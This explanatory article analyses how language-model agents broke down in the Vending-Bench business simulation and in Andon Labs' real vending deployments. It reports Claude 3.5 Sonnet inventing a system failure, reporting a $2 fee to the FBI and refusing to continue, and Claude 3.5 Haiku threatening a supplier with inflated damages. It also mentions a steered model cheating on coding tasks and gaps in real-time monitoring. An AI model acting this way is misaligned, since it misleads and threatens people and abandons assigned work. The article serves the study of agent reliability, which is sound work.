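# How Claude, Gemini, GPT and Other Models Break Down in Long Business Simulations

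## How the vending-machine simulation works and what counts as a breakdown

Vending-Bench is a computer simulation in which a language model runs a small vending-machine business over months of simulated time. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses, released it in February 2025. The work is simple (order snacks and drinks, stock the machine, set prices, collect the cash), and some models made a good profit. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and models from different makers seemed to fail in different ways. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) summarizes the differences as "Sonnet has a meltdown, o3-mini fails to call tools, Gemini falls into despair".

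The parenthesis is based on a few runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini models, all of which have since been replaced several times. Because each company makes different models, it reads like a description of how each company's products generally behave. The open questions are whether it describes those runs correctly and whether the same differences appear in other settings and in later models.

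### Agents, tools and the harness

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works towards a goal. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A model alone only produces text, so developers give it descriptions of tools it can use, such as one for sending email. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a prescribed format, which is known as a tool call. The program around the model then carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. If the model writes that it will send an email but leaves out the tool call, the program doesn't send the email.

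The harness is the program around the model, made up of the loop, the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and any automatic reminders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. Any difference between Claude and Gemini on Vending-Bench is therefore measured under one particular harness. The founders of Andon Labs said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they kept the harness simple and gave every model the same one to avoid favouring any. They conceded that a shared set of instructions might still suit one model better than another for reasons that humans cannot see.

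The context window is the text that the model can see at one moment. The Vending-Bench harness passes along only the most recent 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drops whatever is older. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini the window was full after about 50 simulated days on average. To make up for the loss, the agent has three memory tools without size limits:

- a scratchpad for free notes
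- a key-value store, which files each note under a label
- a vector database, which finds notes by closeness of meaning

A stored note helps only if the agent later looks it up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad, including a comment on whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved them.

### The rules of the business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine at its location. The machine has four rows of three slots, two rows for small items and two for large ones. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for 10 consecutive days. An agent that never trades can still pay the fee for 250 days.

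Each tool call moves simulated time forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. Because the limit is on messages, not days, an agent that does a lot each day gets through fewer simulated days than one that mostly waits. The longest run, by o3-mini, reached day 222. Most runs used around 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

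The simulation represents customers only as a formula. For each product, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplies a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Once a day the program compares the agent's price with the reference price and raises or lowers sales accordingly. It then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, adds random noise, and caps the result at the machine's stock.

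The main agent can email, search the web, check its storage and read its bank balance, but it cannot physically operate the machine. Instead, it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, which has tools for stocking products, setting prices, collecting cash and counting what is in the slots. This setup imitates a digital manager working with a human or a robot on site. The main agent can ask the sub-agent afterwards what it did, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did and other models generally did not.

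The model has no way to quit the Vending-Bench simulation. Andon Labs built the agent in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes the framework's standard agent, which keeps working until the model calls a tool named "submit" to signal that it has finished. If the model stops calling tools, the framework sends a reminder to carry on or submit. Vending-Bench keeps the reminder but removes the option to submit. Whenever the model produces text without a tool call, the harness inserts the line "Continue on your mission by using your tools."

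The reminder makes sense because models sometimes announce a tool call and then don't make it. But the harness keeps sending it after an agent has declared its business closed, in some runs for hundreds of messages. Much of the strangest text in the published traces (the full records of messages, tool calls and results in each run) comes directly after this reminder. Some of what looks like a model's temperament may therefore result largely from a harness that doesn't let the agent quit.

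Later versions changed several of these rules. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete at one location.

### From order to restocking

An ordinary day begins with a notice of what customers bought the day before and whether new email has arrived. The agent then checks its balance and storage. If drinks are running low, it might search the web for wholesalers near its address and email one to ask what it sells. If the email address belongs to a real wholesaler, the program looks up facts about the company with Perplexity, an AI search engine, and GPT-4o uses them to write a reply, which arrives at the start of the next day.

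The agent then places the order in a second email, which must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. In its most profitable run Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each, $117 in all, and noted in the same email that it was selling six or seven a day and eight to ten at weekends. (The weekend rise is part of the customer formula, and the agent had worked it out from its own sales.)

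The agent receives an order confirmation with an expected arrival date. The goods reach storage some days later, and another email announces their arrival. On the expected date, they may not arrive until after the morning. The agent then tells the sub-agent to move them into the machine and set prices. If it gives this instruction before the goods arrive, the result is an error. After a successful restocking, the agent skips to the next morning, reads the sales notice, and occasionally has the sub-agent collect the cash. A profitable run repeats this cycle.

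### Results of the first runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The score is net worth at the end, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. They also had one person do the task for five hours through a chat interface, with the same instructions as the models and no prior knowledge.

| Agent | Net worth, mean | Net worth, minimum | Units sold, mean | Units sold, minimum | Point at which sales ended (% of the run) |
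|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 80.3% |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 | 12.9% |
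| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 118 | 15.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest mean net worth, above even the human's. The minimum is more useful for studying breakdowns, because a mean can hide them completely. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a single sale, but the fifth earned enough to bring the average to $571.85, which looks like a small profit. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. Anyone who leaves an agent in charge of a business needs every run to succeed, which is much harder to achieve than a good average. Anthropic calculates in its testing guide that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the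 time. For five in a row, the figure is about 24%.

Zero units sold is a clearer sign of a breakdown than a low balance, because an agent can lose more money by trading badly than by stopping early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest result, $476, came from a run that sold nothing and then stopped, and equals the starting balance minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o's lowest result was $265.65, although it sold at least 108 units in every run. Six of the nine models had at least one run with no sales.

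In the table, the mean and minimum for Gemini 2.0 Pro are identical to the cent. Five separate runs are very unlikely to produce that, so the row probably reflects a single run. Backlund and Petersson also write that all models had runs in which they went bankrupt, which is hard to reconcile with a lowest net worth of $157.25 unless the missing cash had been spent on stock that was still unsold.

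The human never stopped selling, but one run is too few to show how often people fail. A model with five runs also has five chances of a bad result, while the person had only one. When asked about this, the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task, which is plausible but still a guess. The person haggled over prices, tried a wide range of products and used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, but missed the rise in weekend sales that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found.

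In further runs with GPT-4o mini, Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance and the daily fee. Starting with $100 instead of $500 sharply reduced the number of units sold. Starting with $2,500 increased it only slightly, and results varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100, about when the fee alone would have used up the $500. Removing the fee did not help, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

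### Three kinds of breakdown

The three phrases in the original comparison describe different kinds of things. "Meltdown" describes an agent's tone, failing to call tools describes its actions, and "despair" describes a feeling. A single message could fit all three if the agent announced in capitals that everything is lost and called no tool. For two readers to classify the same trace the same way, the classes have to be defined by signs that both can see in the trace.

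A breakdown is a stretch of a run in which the agent stops pursuing its task effectively after a perceived failure and does not soon return to it. It starts with the first message in which the agent treats something as having gone wrong, such as missing goods or an unexpected charge. It ends only if the agent goes back to ordering, stocking, pricing or collecting cash. An agent that sends two puzzled emails and then checks its storage again has not broken down. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, but stretches of hundreds of messages are rarely borderline.

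- Escalation is a breakdown in which each step brings harsher demands, threats or appeals to higher authority. The signs are in the emails and searches: sums that rise, deadlines that shrink, recipients with more power than the last ones. One angry email is not enough, since a reader needs at least two steps to compare.
- Despair is a breakdown in which the agent describes its situation as hopeless and gives up. Both parts are necessary. Gloomy remarks from an agent that goes on restocking do not count.
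- Stalling is a breakdown in which the agent keeps running but takes no useful action and shows little or no dramatic language. It may skip from morning to morning beside an empty machine, or write that it is calling a tool and never produce the call.

A breakdown label applies to one part of the trace, not to the whole run, and certainly not to the company that made the model. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best-known failure begins as escalation and ends with empty replies to the reminder.

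Studies of other agents suggest how far such labels can be trusted. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 50 traces of agents doing scientific research. After five rounds of refining the categories, the experts reached a kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, than on failures that require judging the agent's reasoning. Similarly, on one of the two sets of traces in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed almost perfectly about the step at which a run went wrong (0.91), but their agreement on the category of error was only fair.

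A third project, *Failure as a Process* (2026), reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for agreement between two annotators on failed coding runs. Both annotators worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them towards the same answers. Backlund and Petersson report no agreement check for their own comparison. Signs such as a shrinking deadline or a missing tool call should be the most reliable, and the distinction between gloom and despair the least reliable.

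"Despair" here describes what a model writes and does, and leaves open whether it feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence its behavior, and states that this does not show whether the model has feelings. Even these internal patterns can't be reliably inferred from the model's wording. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An agent that stalls while writing flat, polite messages may therefore be more similar internally to a despairing one than their messages suggest.

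## The first mistake that most failing runs share

After reading the traces, Backlund and Petersson concluded that models respond differently to a perceived failure but usually reach it the same way. The agent tries to restock the machine before its order has arrived, receives an error, and settles on a wrong explanation without checking again. They describe some version of this in runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so models from all three makers made this mistake.

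"Usually" is the researchers' judgement, and they don't count how many runs it covers. The runs without a single sale give it some indirect support, since an agent that never sells anything must have failed at or before its first restocking. These failures may not all involve a delivery date, because the weaker models occasionally failed even to place an order.

### One order, day by day

Goods may arrive after the morning of the date in the supplier's confirmation, so an agent that assumes they are available that morning may act a few hours too early. The table below follows one order. The day numbers are examples, but the events follow the simulation's rules and the published traces.

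| Time | In the simulation | What a failing agent does | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A wholesaler receives the agent's order | Waits for a reply | Nothing is wrong yet |
| Day 2, morning | A confirmation arrives and gives day 5 as the expected date | Plans to restock on day 5 | Planning to restock after the arrival email |
| Day 5, morning | The goods are still in transit | Tells the sub-agent to restock and gets an error | Checking storage first |
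| Day 5, later | The goods reach storage and an email announces them | Looks for someone to fix the "problem" | Checking storage again |
| **Day 6, morning** | **The goods are in storage** | **Treats the delivery as failed** | **Repeating the instruction from day 5** |
| Day 7 onwards | The machine stays empty and the $2 fee continues | Acts on the false explanation | The same instruction still works |

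Waiting from day 5 to day 6 would have fixed everything. It takes one tool call and costs $2 plus, at worst, a day's sales. Backlund and Petersson point out that a human could easily recover by waiting for the arrival email or checking storage later.

A model can still recover after day 6. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, then noticed more than 800 messages later that the arrival email was dated after its restocking attempt. It asked the sub-agent to restock again, and this time the restocking worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku's goods also arrived, but it had checked its storage only once, before they came.

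The sub-agent's error message was correct that the goods were not in storage, but it did not include the reason. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a paper on agents that perform long tasks, offers one way to describe what the agent should have done with this message. It uses a belief state, b(s) = P(s | h), which is the probability that the world is in state s given the history h that the agent has seen so far.

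Suppose an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the goods will come that afternoon and a 5% chance that they will never come. Storage is empty that morning in both cases, so the error is equally likely either way and shouldn't change those probabilities. Checking again the next morning would show which is true, because storage would be full only if the goods had come.

The failing agents treated the error as evidence of a much bigger problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about a system failure, Haiku about a supplier who had taken its money and sent nothing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about being down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. In another Sonnet run, sales were poor because the agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location and began looking into permits for a new site.

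### What keeps the error alive

A wrong guess on day 5 would do little harm if the agent dropped it on day 6. The visible history, the daily fee and the automatic reminder all make the agent less likely to drop it.

The context window includes the model's own messages. If the agent writes that the delivery system is broken, it later reads that sentence as input, with nothing marking it as a guess. The sentence would eventually drop out of the 30,000-token window, but an agent that keeps writing emails about the broken system keeps adding new copies. The confirmation email appears only once, so it can drop out while copies of the false claim remain.

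*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), an analysis of how agents fail on long tasks, calls the general pattern a "false assumption". The agent accepts something early on without verifying it, relies on it for many steps, and treats later results as confirmation instead of reasons to check it. Its reasoning can be consistent throughout and still be wrong. *Beyond Memory* describes a related condition, "belief trapping", in which an agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. The paper's proposed remedy includes a separate component that checks whether the evidence supports each new belief. The Vending-Bench harness has no such component, so the model has to question its own earlier messages.

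The simulation charges $2 a day whether or not the goods have arrived, so the charge can't show which explanation is right. But to an agent that has already written that its business is collapsing, the shrinking balance looks like confirmation. A co-host of the Latent Space interview suggested that repetition itself might push an agent further off course, since an agent that has tried to shut down keeps seeing the charge. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misread the bankruptcy rule. It took ten days without sales to mean failure, when the actual condition is ten days without paying the fee, so it was working against a deadline that did not exist. The fee can't be the whole explanation, however, because removing it did not raise GPT-4o mini's sales.

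The agent must respond to the reminder with a tool call, but the reminder contains no information about the delivery. The agent can still wait, since skipping to the next morning is a tool call. But it may already have written that the business is closed before the reminder appears. Some agents responded by repeating why they could not go on, which added the false story to the context window again.

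### Whether memory limits cause the failures

Backlund and Petersson write in their abstract that the breakdowns do not seem to stem from memory limits. In the body of the paper, they argue only that growing input alone can't explain why performance declines. Memory could still contribute in other ways, such as through the loss of a useful email or the presence of too much old text.

The paper's main evidence is a comparison, for each model, between the average day the agent stopped selling and the average day its 30,000-token context window filled up.

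| Model | Days until sales stop | Days until memory is full | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

Growing input doesn't seem to be why sales stop. The input stays about the same length once the window is full, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point. Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson add that all these models accept inputs of at least 100,000 tokens, well above the 30,000 used here.

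Gemini 2.0 Pro accounts for almost all of the weakness in this correlation. It stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111, far later than any other model. Its figures also probably come from a single run, not five. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Also leaving out Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose window filled earliest, gives about 0.84, so the higher correlation doesn't depend on including that model.

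Both correlations are imprecise because there are so few models. Conventional 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.56 to 0.75 for all nine models and from about 0.25 to 0.96 for the remaining eight, so the original correlation was not strong evidence that memory and failure are unrelated. Removing an inconvenient row after seeing the result is also somewhat suspect, even though there is an independent reason to distrust that row.

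The higher correlation doesn't prove that full memory causes failure, because both columns count simulated days and some agents use many more messages per day than others. For example, two agents might both fill their windows after 500 messages and both stop selling after 1,000 because of a mistake unrelated to memory. If the first uses 10 messages a day, its window is full on day 50 and its sales stop on day 100. If the second uses 25 messages a day, the same things happen on days 20 and 40. The table would then show early filling alongside early failure, although memory played no part in the failures. The limit of 2,000 messages strengthens the effect, because it lets the first agent reach day 200 but stops the second by day 80.

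A breakdown can also affect how quickly the context window fills. An agent that has stopped running the business and only skips to the next day produces little text per day, so its window takes longer to fill. This may have happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after about a sixth of its run. A better test would look at each run separately and count the messages before sales stop and before the window fills.

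An agent can fail late in a run without becoming any less capable, because each new order is another chance to restock too early. If, for illustration, every order had a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a breakdown, about 64% of agents would have broken down by their twentieth order. An agent could therefore sell successfully for 100 days and then fail because of the same mistake that stopped another agent in its first week.

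### The memory experiment and later evidence

Changing the size of the context window is a more direct test than comparing models. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini five times each with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Agents with more memory did worse, though those with the smallest window still declined over time. The agents used their note-taking tools about equally often in all three versions, so those with small windows did not make up for having less memory by taking more notes.

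Doubling the window hurt performance, which is good evidence against a simple shortage of memory. If the agents had failed because the harness dropped old text too soon, a larger window should have helped. The result fits the opposite problem, too much old text. A larger window keeps old errors and wrong explanations in view for longer, which may be one reason it hurt. The experiment covers only one fairly weak model, whose results varied widely from run to run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

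In the 2026 Latent Space interview, Axel Backlund recalled that "very filled up context windows" had "crashed the models, sort of", and called this almost the main takeaway. He added that in early 2025 AI companies weren't yet training their models for long contexts. His account is a recollection, not a new measurement, and it is compatible with the paper's memory experiment even though it sounds like a reversal of the paper. Lukas Petersson said in the same conversation that the models had a sliding context window of constant size. Once full, the window stayed full in both profitable and failing runs. A full window alone therefore can't explain why one run collapsed and another didn't, and the window's contents may matter more than its size.

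Later work also found that giving a model more text did not always help. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an open version of the vending task and two other simulated businesses. In one, an agent runs an online content platform and tries to keep users active. The researchers varied the agent's context window from the last 32 steps to the last 1,024. Gemini 3 Pro did best at 128 steps and got steadily worse beyond that, while Gemini 3 Flash improved, declined and then recovered at 1,024 as the window grew.

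Giving the agent an organised memory helped more reliably. In the vending task, Gemini 3 Flash's average net worth rose from about $5,700 to between $7,400 and $10,100, depending on which of four memory systems it had, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about $11,300 to between $13,700 and $18,900. Some of the memory systems did not help in the other businesses. These figures measure profit, not breakdowns, but they suggest that a few well-chosen facts help more than a longer transcript.

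Losing old text doesn't necessarily ruin a business either. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of a year in online retail, 18 models each completed five runs with a 128,000-token context window. Whenever the window was nearly full, the harness deleted about half of it, starting with the oldest messages. This happened 1,495 times across the 90 runs. GPT-5.5 lost about 28 windows' worth of text over a year and still finished with the third-highest average assets, even though two of its five runs went bankrupt. Kimi K2.6 lost about three and a half windows' worth and came third from last.

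In the same study, growth slowed after the first quarter of the year but held steady towards the end, which only partly supports the common belief that agents collapse late in a long run. The models did lose sight of useful facts, which can waste time and money without causing a breakdown. About a third of their catalogue and supplier searches repeated one from earlier in the same run, and only 2.1% of their tool calls used the permanent notebook.

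### The same obstacle in newer agents

Models from 2026 still try to stock machines with goods they don't have. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents run 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 sent 49 restocking requests for seven sites. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items but had not checked which products they were, and another order was still in transit. The simulator rejected all 49 requests. Kimi K3 then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which would have saved the failing runs in Vending-Bench.

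AutoVend makes this response easier. Its instructions state that goods in transit can't go on the shelves and that a delivery may come earlier or later than promised. Each day's deliveries also arrive before the agent starts work, so it never has to wait from morning until afternoon for them. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a planning error, so it can't show how often newer agents react so calmly.

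Another of their examples shows an agent recovering from a mistake without learning from it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units each of a product when the warehouse held only three. After the rejections, it sensibly sent the three units to one site. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests, repaired the error in the same way, and kept trading. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the feedback corrected the agent's immediate action but didn't change its longer-term behavior.

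Vending-Bench's second version adds delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI, which should make missing goods more common. Yet Backlund said in the interview that models now get through the full simulated year "all the time", whereas earlier ones crashed out sooner. If so, collapses have become rarer even though goods go missing more often, because agents now respond differently when it happens.

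A shared first mistake also makes the early runs more useful for comparing models. Runs that ended in legal threats, declarations of hopelessness or hundreds of messages without a valid tool call all included a failed restocking, so that error alone can't explain the different endings. By the time they made it, though, the agents had written different notes and emails, spent different amounts of money and used up different parts of their context windows. A controlled comparison would give every model the same history up to the error and let each continue from there many times. Backlund and Petersson report no such test, so the evidence that models break down differently comes from what each agent did after the error in its own run.

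## Legal threats and appeals to the authorities in Claude runs

In the best-known Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a $2 fee to the FBI. It was the model's shortest run, at about 18 simulated days and 1,076 messages, and the breakdown began with the usual attempt to restock before the goods had arrived. Backlund and Petersson print excerpts with message numbers, which show how each step led to the next.

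### How a $2 fee became a federal crime

At message 190 the agent searched the web for emergency contacts for a "vending machine system failure", and included "CEO", "CTO" and "escalation path" in the query. No system had failed, and the machine had no support team. But the agent had already assumed a failure and planned to contact someone more senior, and it stuck with both the assumption and the plan.

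Three messages later, the agent emailed an "Executive Team" about a "critical system failure". It claimed to have tried every technical and operational channel without a response. It had in fact received no replies, because the simulation generates them only from wholesalers that exist. The agent seems to have treated each unanswered email as a reason to write to someone higher up.

Message 245 is a "final notice" to "All Concerned Parties" that the business is about to close. It repeats the report of a system failure from the earlier emails and adds a deadline of less than 24 hours. The deadline probably came from the agent's mistaken belief that ten days without sales meant failure. The agent still had enough cash to pay the daily fee for at least 238 more days. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson said that the agent had given up and wanted to save its remaining money. Closing would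 have been sensible for a business that couldn't operate, but the simulation has no tool for it, so the notice only added the claim of a closure to the agent's own context window.

The simulation then charged the next $2. Before the closure notice, the agent had no reason to see this charge as anything but rent. At message 311 it called the charge "unauthorized" and complained to the financial, technical, legal and executive departments all at once. As proof, it wrote that it had officially terminated the business on 15 February 2025, stopped all operations and sent closure notices, but its only evidence was its own earlier statements.

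At message 359, the agent wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with copies to the same imaginary departments. The email combined the two earlier complaints, now describing the system failure as a "compromised vending machine system" and the unauthorized charge as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The step from message 311 to 359 would be reasonable if a stranger really were taking money from a closed account. It is strange because the closure never happened and the agent had only assumed the system failure, since at least message 190.

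In the interview, Petersson recalled a slightly different order, with the capital letters and the notices about unauthorized charges coming after the FBI had failed to reply. By the published numbers, the complaint about the fee came 48 messages before the FBI email, and the agent was already writing "URGENT" in its subject lines at message 193. The text in which the agent stopped writing to anyone did come later.

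### What the reminder added

The reminder appears only after messages without a tool call. Every step up to the FBI email was a tool call, so the reminder can't directly explain any of these emails. It matters from message 390 onwards.

In message 391 the agent refused, calling this its final response. Its five reasons included that the business was dead, that it had surrendered all assets to the FBI, and that no mission could continue. It had surrendered nothing and had only sent an email, but it now treated that report to the FBI as a transfer of responsibility, just as it had earlier treated the closure notice as an actual closure.

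At message 410, the harness again sent the reminder to go back to work. The agent replied with text in the form of an automated entry in a federal crime database. In it, the agent denied access to the "deceased business", cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and listed possible offences, including attempts to "use surrendered tools" and "continue non-existent mission". The words "tools" and "mission" came from the reminder, which the agent was treating as evidence of a crime.

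The same entry lists "crime statistics" of $24 stolen and $476 "under attack". These add up to the $500 starting balance, so the agent was counting every fee since the start of the run as theft, including fees charged before its supposed closure. They also leave no money unaccounted for that could have gone to a supplier, so the agent had apparently still not paid for the order that led to the episode.

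By message 430 the agent was citing the laws of physics rather than the FBI. In a notice about "universal constants", it declared that the business did not physically exist and that its quantum state had collapsed. Message 471 described "complete silence" in square brackets. The final message, 1,076, was empty.

Only tool calls move the simulated clock. If the agent made none after message 471, then about half of the last 600 messages were reminders, and all of them fell at the same simulated moment. The run's final net worth supports this, since it was $476, the same figure as in the mock database entry. No further fee had come out, but no new morning could come either, and with it no delivery email to correct the agent. (It is also unclear why the run ended at 1,076 messages. The agent had not reached the limit of 2,000, and it could still pay the fee.)

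### A claim that grew to $54,520.50

Sonnet asked the authorities for help without accusing anyone in particular. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, threatened a supplier named Adrian Everett. It had missed the delivery and accused Everett of charging it and sending nothing.

Haiku emailed Everett every day. Its first emails gave 30 days' notice of legal action, but the notice period later shrank to one second. Replies arrive only the next morning, so Everett could not have met a deadline that fell before then. Haiku also complained that his response was "deliberately evasive", which suggests that he had answered. If so, Haiku's demands grew despite a reply, so silence can't be the only cause of escalation.

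In the one-second email, the agent demands $30,926.50 for an order worth $272.50. In a later message, it raises the total to $54,520.50 and mentions a timeline of 124 days. It gives no breakdown there, but subtracting the order and 124 daily fees leaves exactly $54,000, so the agent probably calculated both totals the same way.

| Part of the claim | One-second email | Message 1,781 |
|---|---|---|
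| Undelivered goods | $272.50 | $272.50 |
| Daily fees at $2 | $154 (77 days) | $248 (124 days, inferred) |
| "Total business destruction" | $30,500 | $54,000 (inferred) |
| **Total** | **$30,926.50** | **$54,520.50** |

The sums are correct, which is surprising given that the agent also uses phrases such as "beyond infinity". It multiplied the number of days by the fee and added the price of the order. But the round figure for the destruction of the business has no visible basis, and it makes up about 99% of each total. The second claim is 200 times the price of the goods, which were in the agent's own storage.

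The paper numbers the one-second email as message 1460 in the main text but 1081 in the longer excerpt in the appendix. Either could be a copying error, because both numbers also appear in excerpts from other models' runs (1460 in Sonnet's most profitable run and 1081 in a Gemini 2.0 Flash run). The appendix places the email before messages 1319 and 1781, which fits the lower number. Message 1319 also repeats the email's 77 days and its total, so the agent may have copied old text instead of recounting.

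The agent sent messages 1,319 and 1,781 to its sub-agent, not to Everett. Under the title "total nuclear legal intervention", it asked for a timeline of the dispute, a damages calculation, a small-claims form, a press release and a social media campaign. The sub-agent could do none of this because it can only tend the machine. If the agent had told it to restock, the goods would have gone on sale.

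The wording escalated much faster than the plan. Both messages open with a timeline and a calculation of damages, but the timeline is "forensically apocalyptic" in message 1,319 and "quantum absolute total ultimate beyond infinity" in message 1,781. Backlund and Petersson report that the daily fee had used up the agent's funds by the end. An agent that pays $272.50 out of $500 and buys nothing else can afford 113 daily fees, so its account would be empty after 124 days.

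All the published Haiku messages are tool calls, so the harness had no reason to send a reminder after them. Together with the first half of the Sonnet run, this is fairly good evidence that an agent with a working email tool can keep escalating its complaints without the reminder. The reminder better explains what Sonnet wrote after it stopped using tools.

### A Sonnet run without threats

Sonnet's second-shortest run also went wrong, but the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location and didn't allege a crime or accuse anyone. It looked into permits for a new site. It also tried to obtain an EIN (the number that identifies a business to the US tax authority) and set up meetings with vendors to discuss other sites and other kinds of business.

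This run has permits, registration numbers and meetings, which give it the same official tone as the FBI run. But Backlund and Petersson mention no accusations, shrinking deadlines or appeals to higher authority, so it doesn't meet the definition of escalation.

The two runs used the same model, tools and instructions, so if Claude 3.5 Sonnet simply reacted to failure with legal escalation, the second run should have included some. One difference may be that the agent in the second run had a problem it could work on. It could try to improve weak sales by moving the machine, for example, while the agent in the other run could do little about an unexplained charge on a closed account except complain.

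### Grand language in real vending businesses

Andon Labs later put agents in charge of physical vending machines, with human customers and real delays. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations and a third acted as their chief executive. The chief executive ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a later model than the two used in the vending simulation.

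Customers had asked for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff processed by hand, and for a while the staff didn't respond. In its written reasoning, the chief executive agent described a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in capital letters, among skulls and lightning bolts. It listed a blocked task, more than 30 minutes without a response, and the destruction of payments, customer service and the "empire". The agent wrote many similar passages, along with many notes and tasks that had almost no practical meaning.

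Unlike Haiku, this agent had its facts right. The refunds were stuck and the staff hadn't answered, but its reaction was out of proportion to a half-hour wait. The reaction also wasn't addressed to any outsider, since the published text is the agent's reasoning, not an email to a bank or the police.

Andon Labs found that many of the models it tested tended to use such language, and that it seemed to increase as models interacted with themselves and each other. It was usually strongest in messages between agents. In a milder example, a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, and an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours. The chief executive replied that the idea meant an "empire transformation" and told the agent to "execute with empire precision".

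In extreme cases, the sense of urgency became so strong that agents stopped using their tools efficiently. This is the main practical problem the report identifies, and it fits Haiku's attempt to start a lawsuit through a restocking assistant. The report also identifies a risk of dangerous misunderstandings, which could arise if another system or person took a word like "nuclear" literally.

The company looked for actions to match the language and found none. No agent tried to collect sensitive information about customers or resisted maintenance or shutdown, and no operations agent tried to overrule the chief executive. This is reassuring, but the agents had few opportunities to act this way. A human had to approve each purchase, and human review had stopped at least one unsuitable email. The monitoring also had gaps, because the models that watched the agents in real time saw only short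 stretches of text at once.

The same report describes an appeal to higher authority that worked. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had offered everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1 during a "happy hour". After being asked whether it could afford this, it sent Andon Labs an "urgent financial alert" in capital letters. It listed costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40 and asked whether to revise the orders, and the exchange led it to cancel them. Capital letters and an urgent message to a superior therefore don't prove a breakdown. In this case the problem was real, the recipient existed, and the agent acted on the outcome.

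### The overnight conversations

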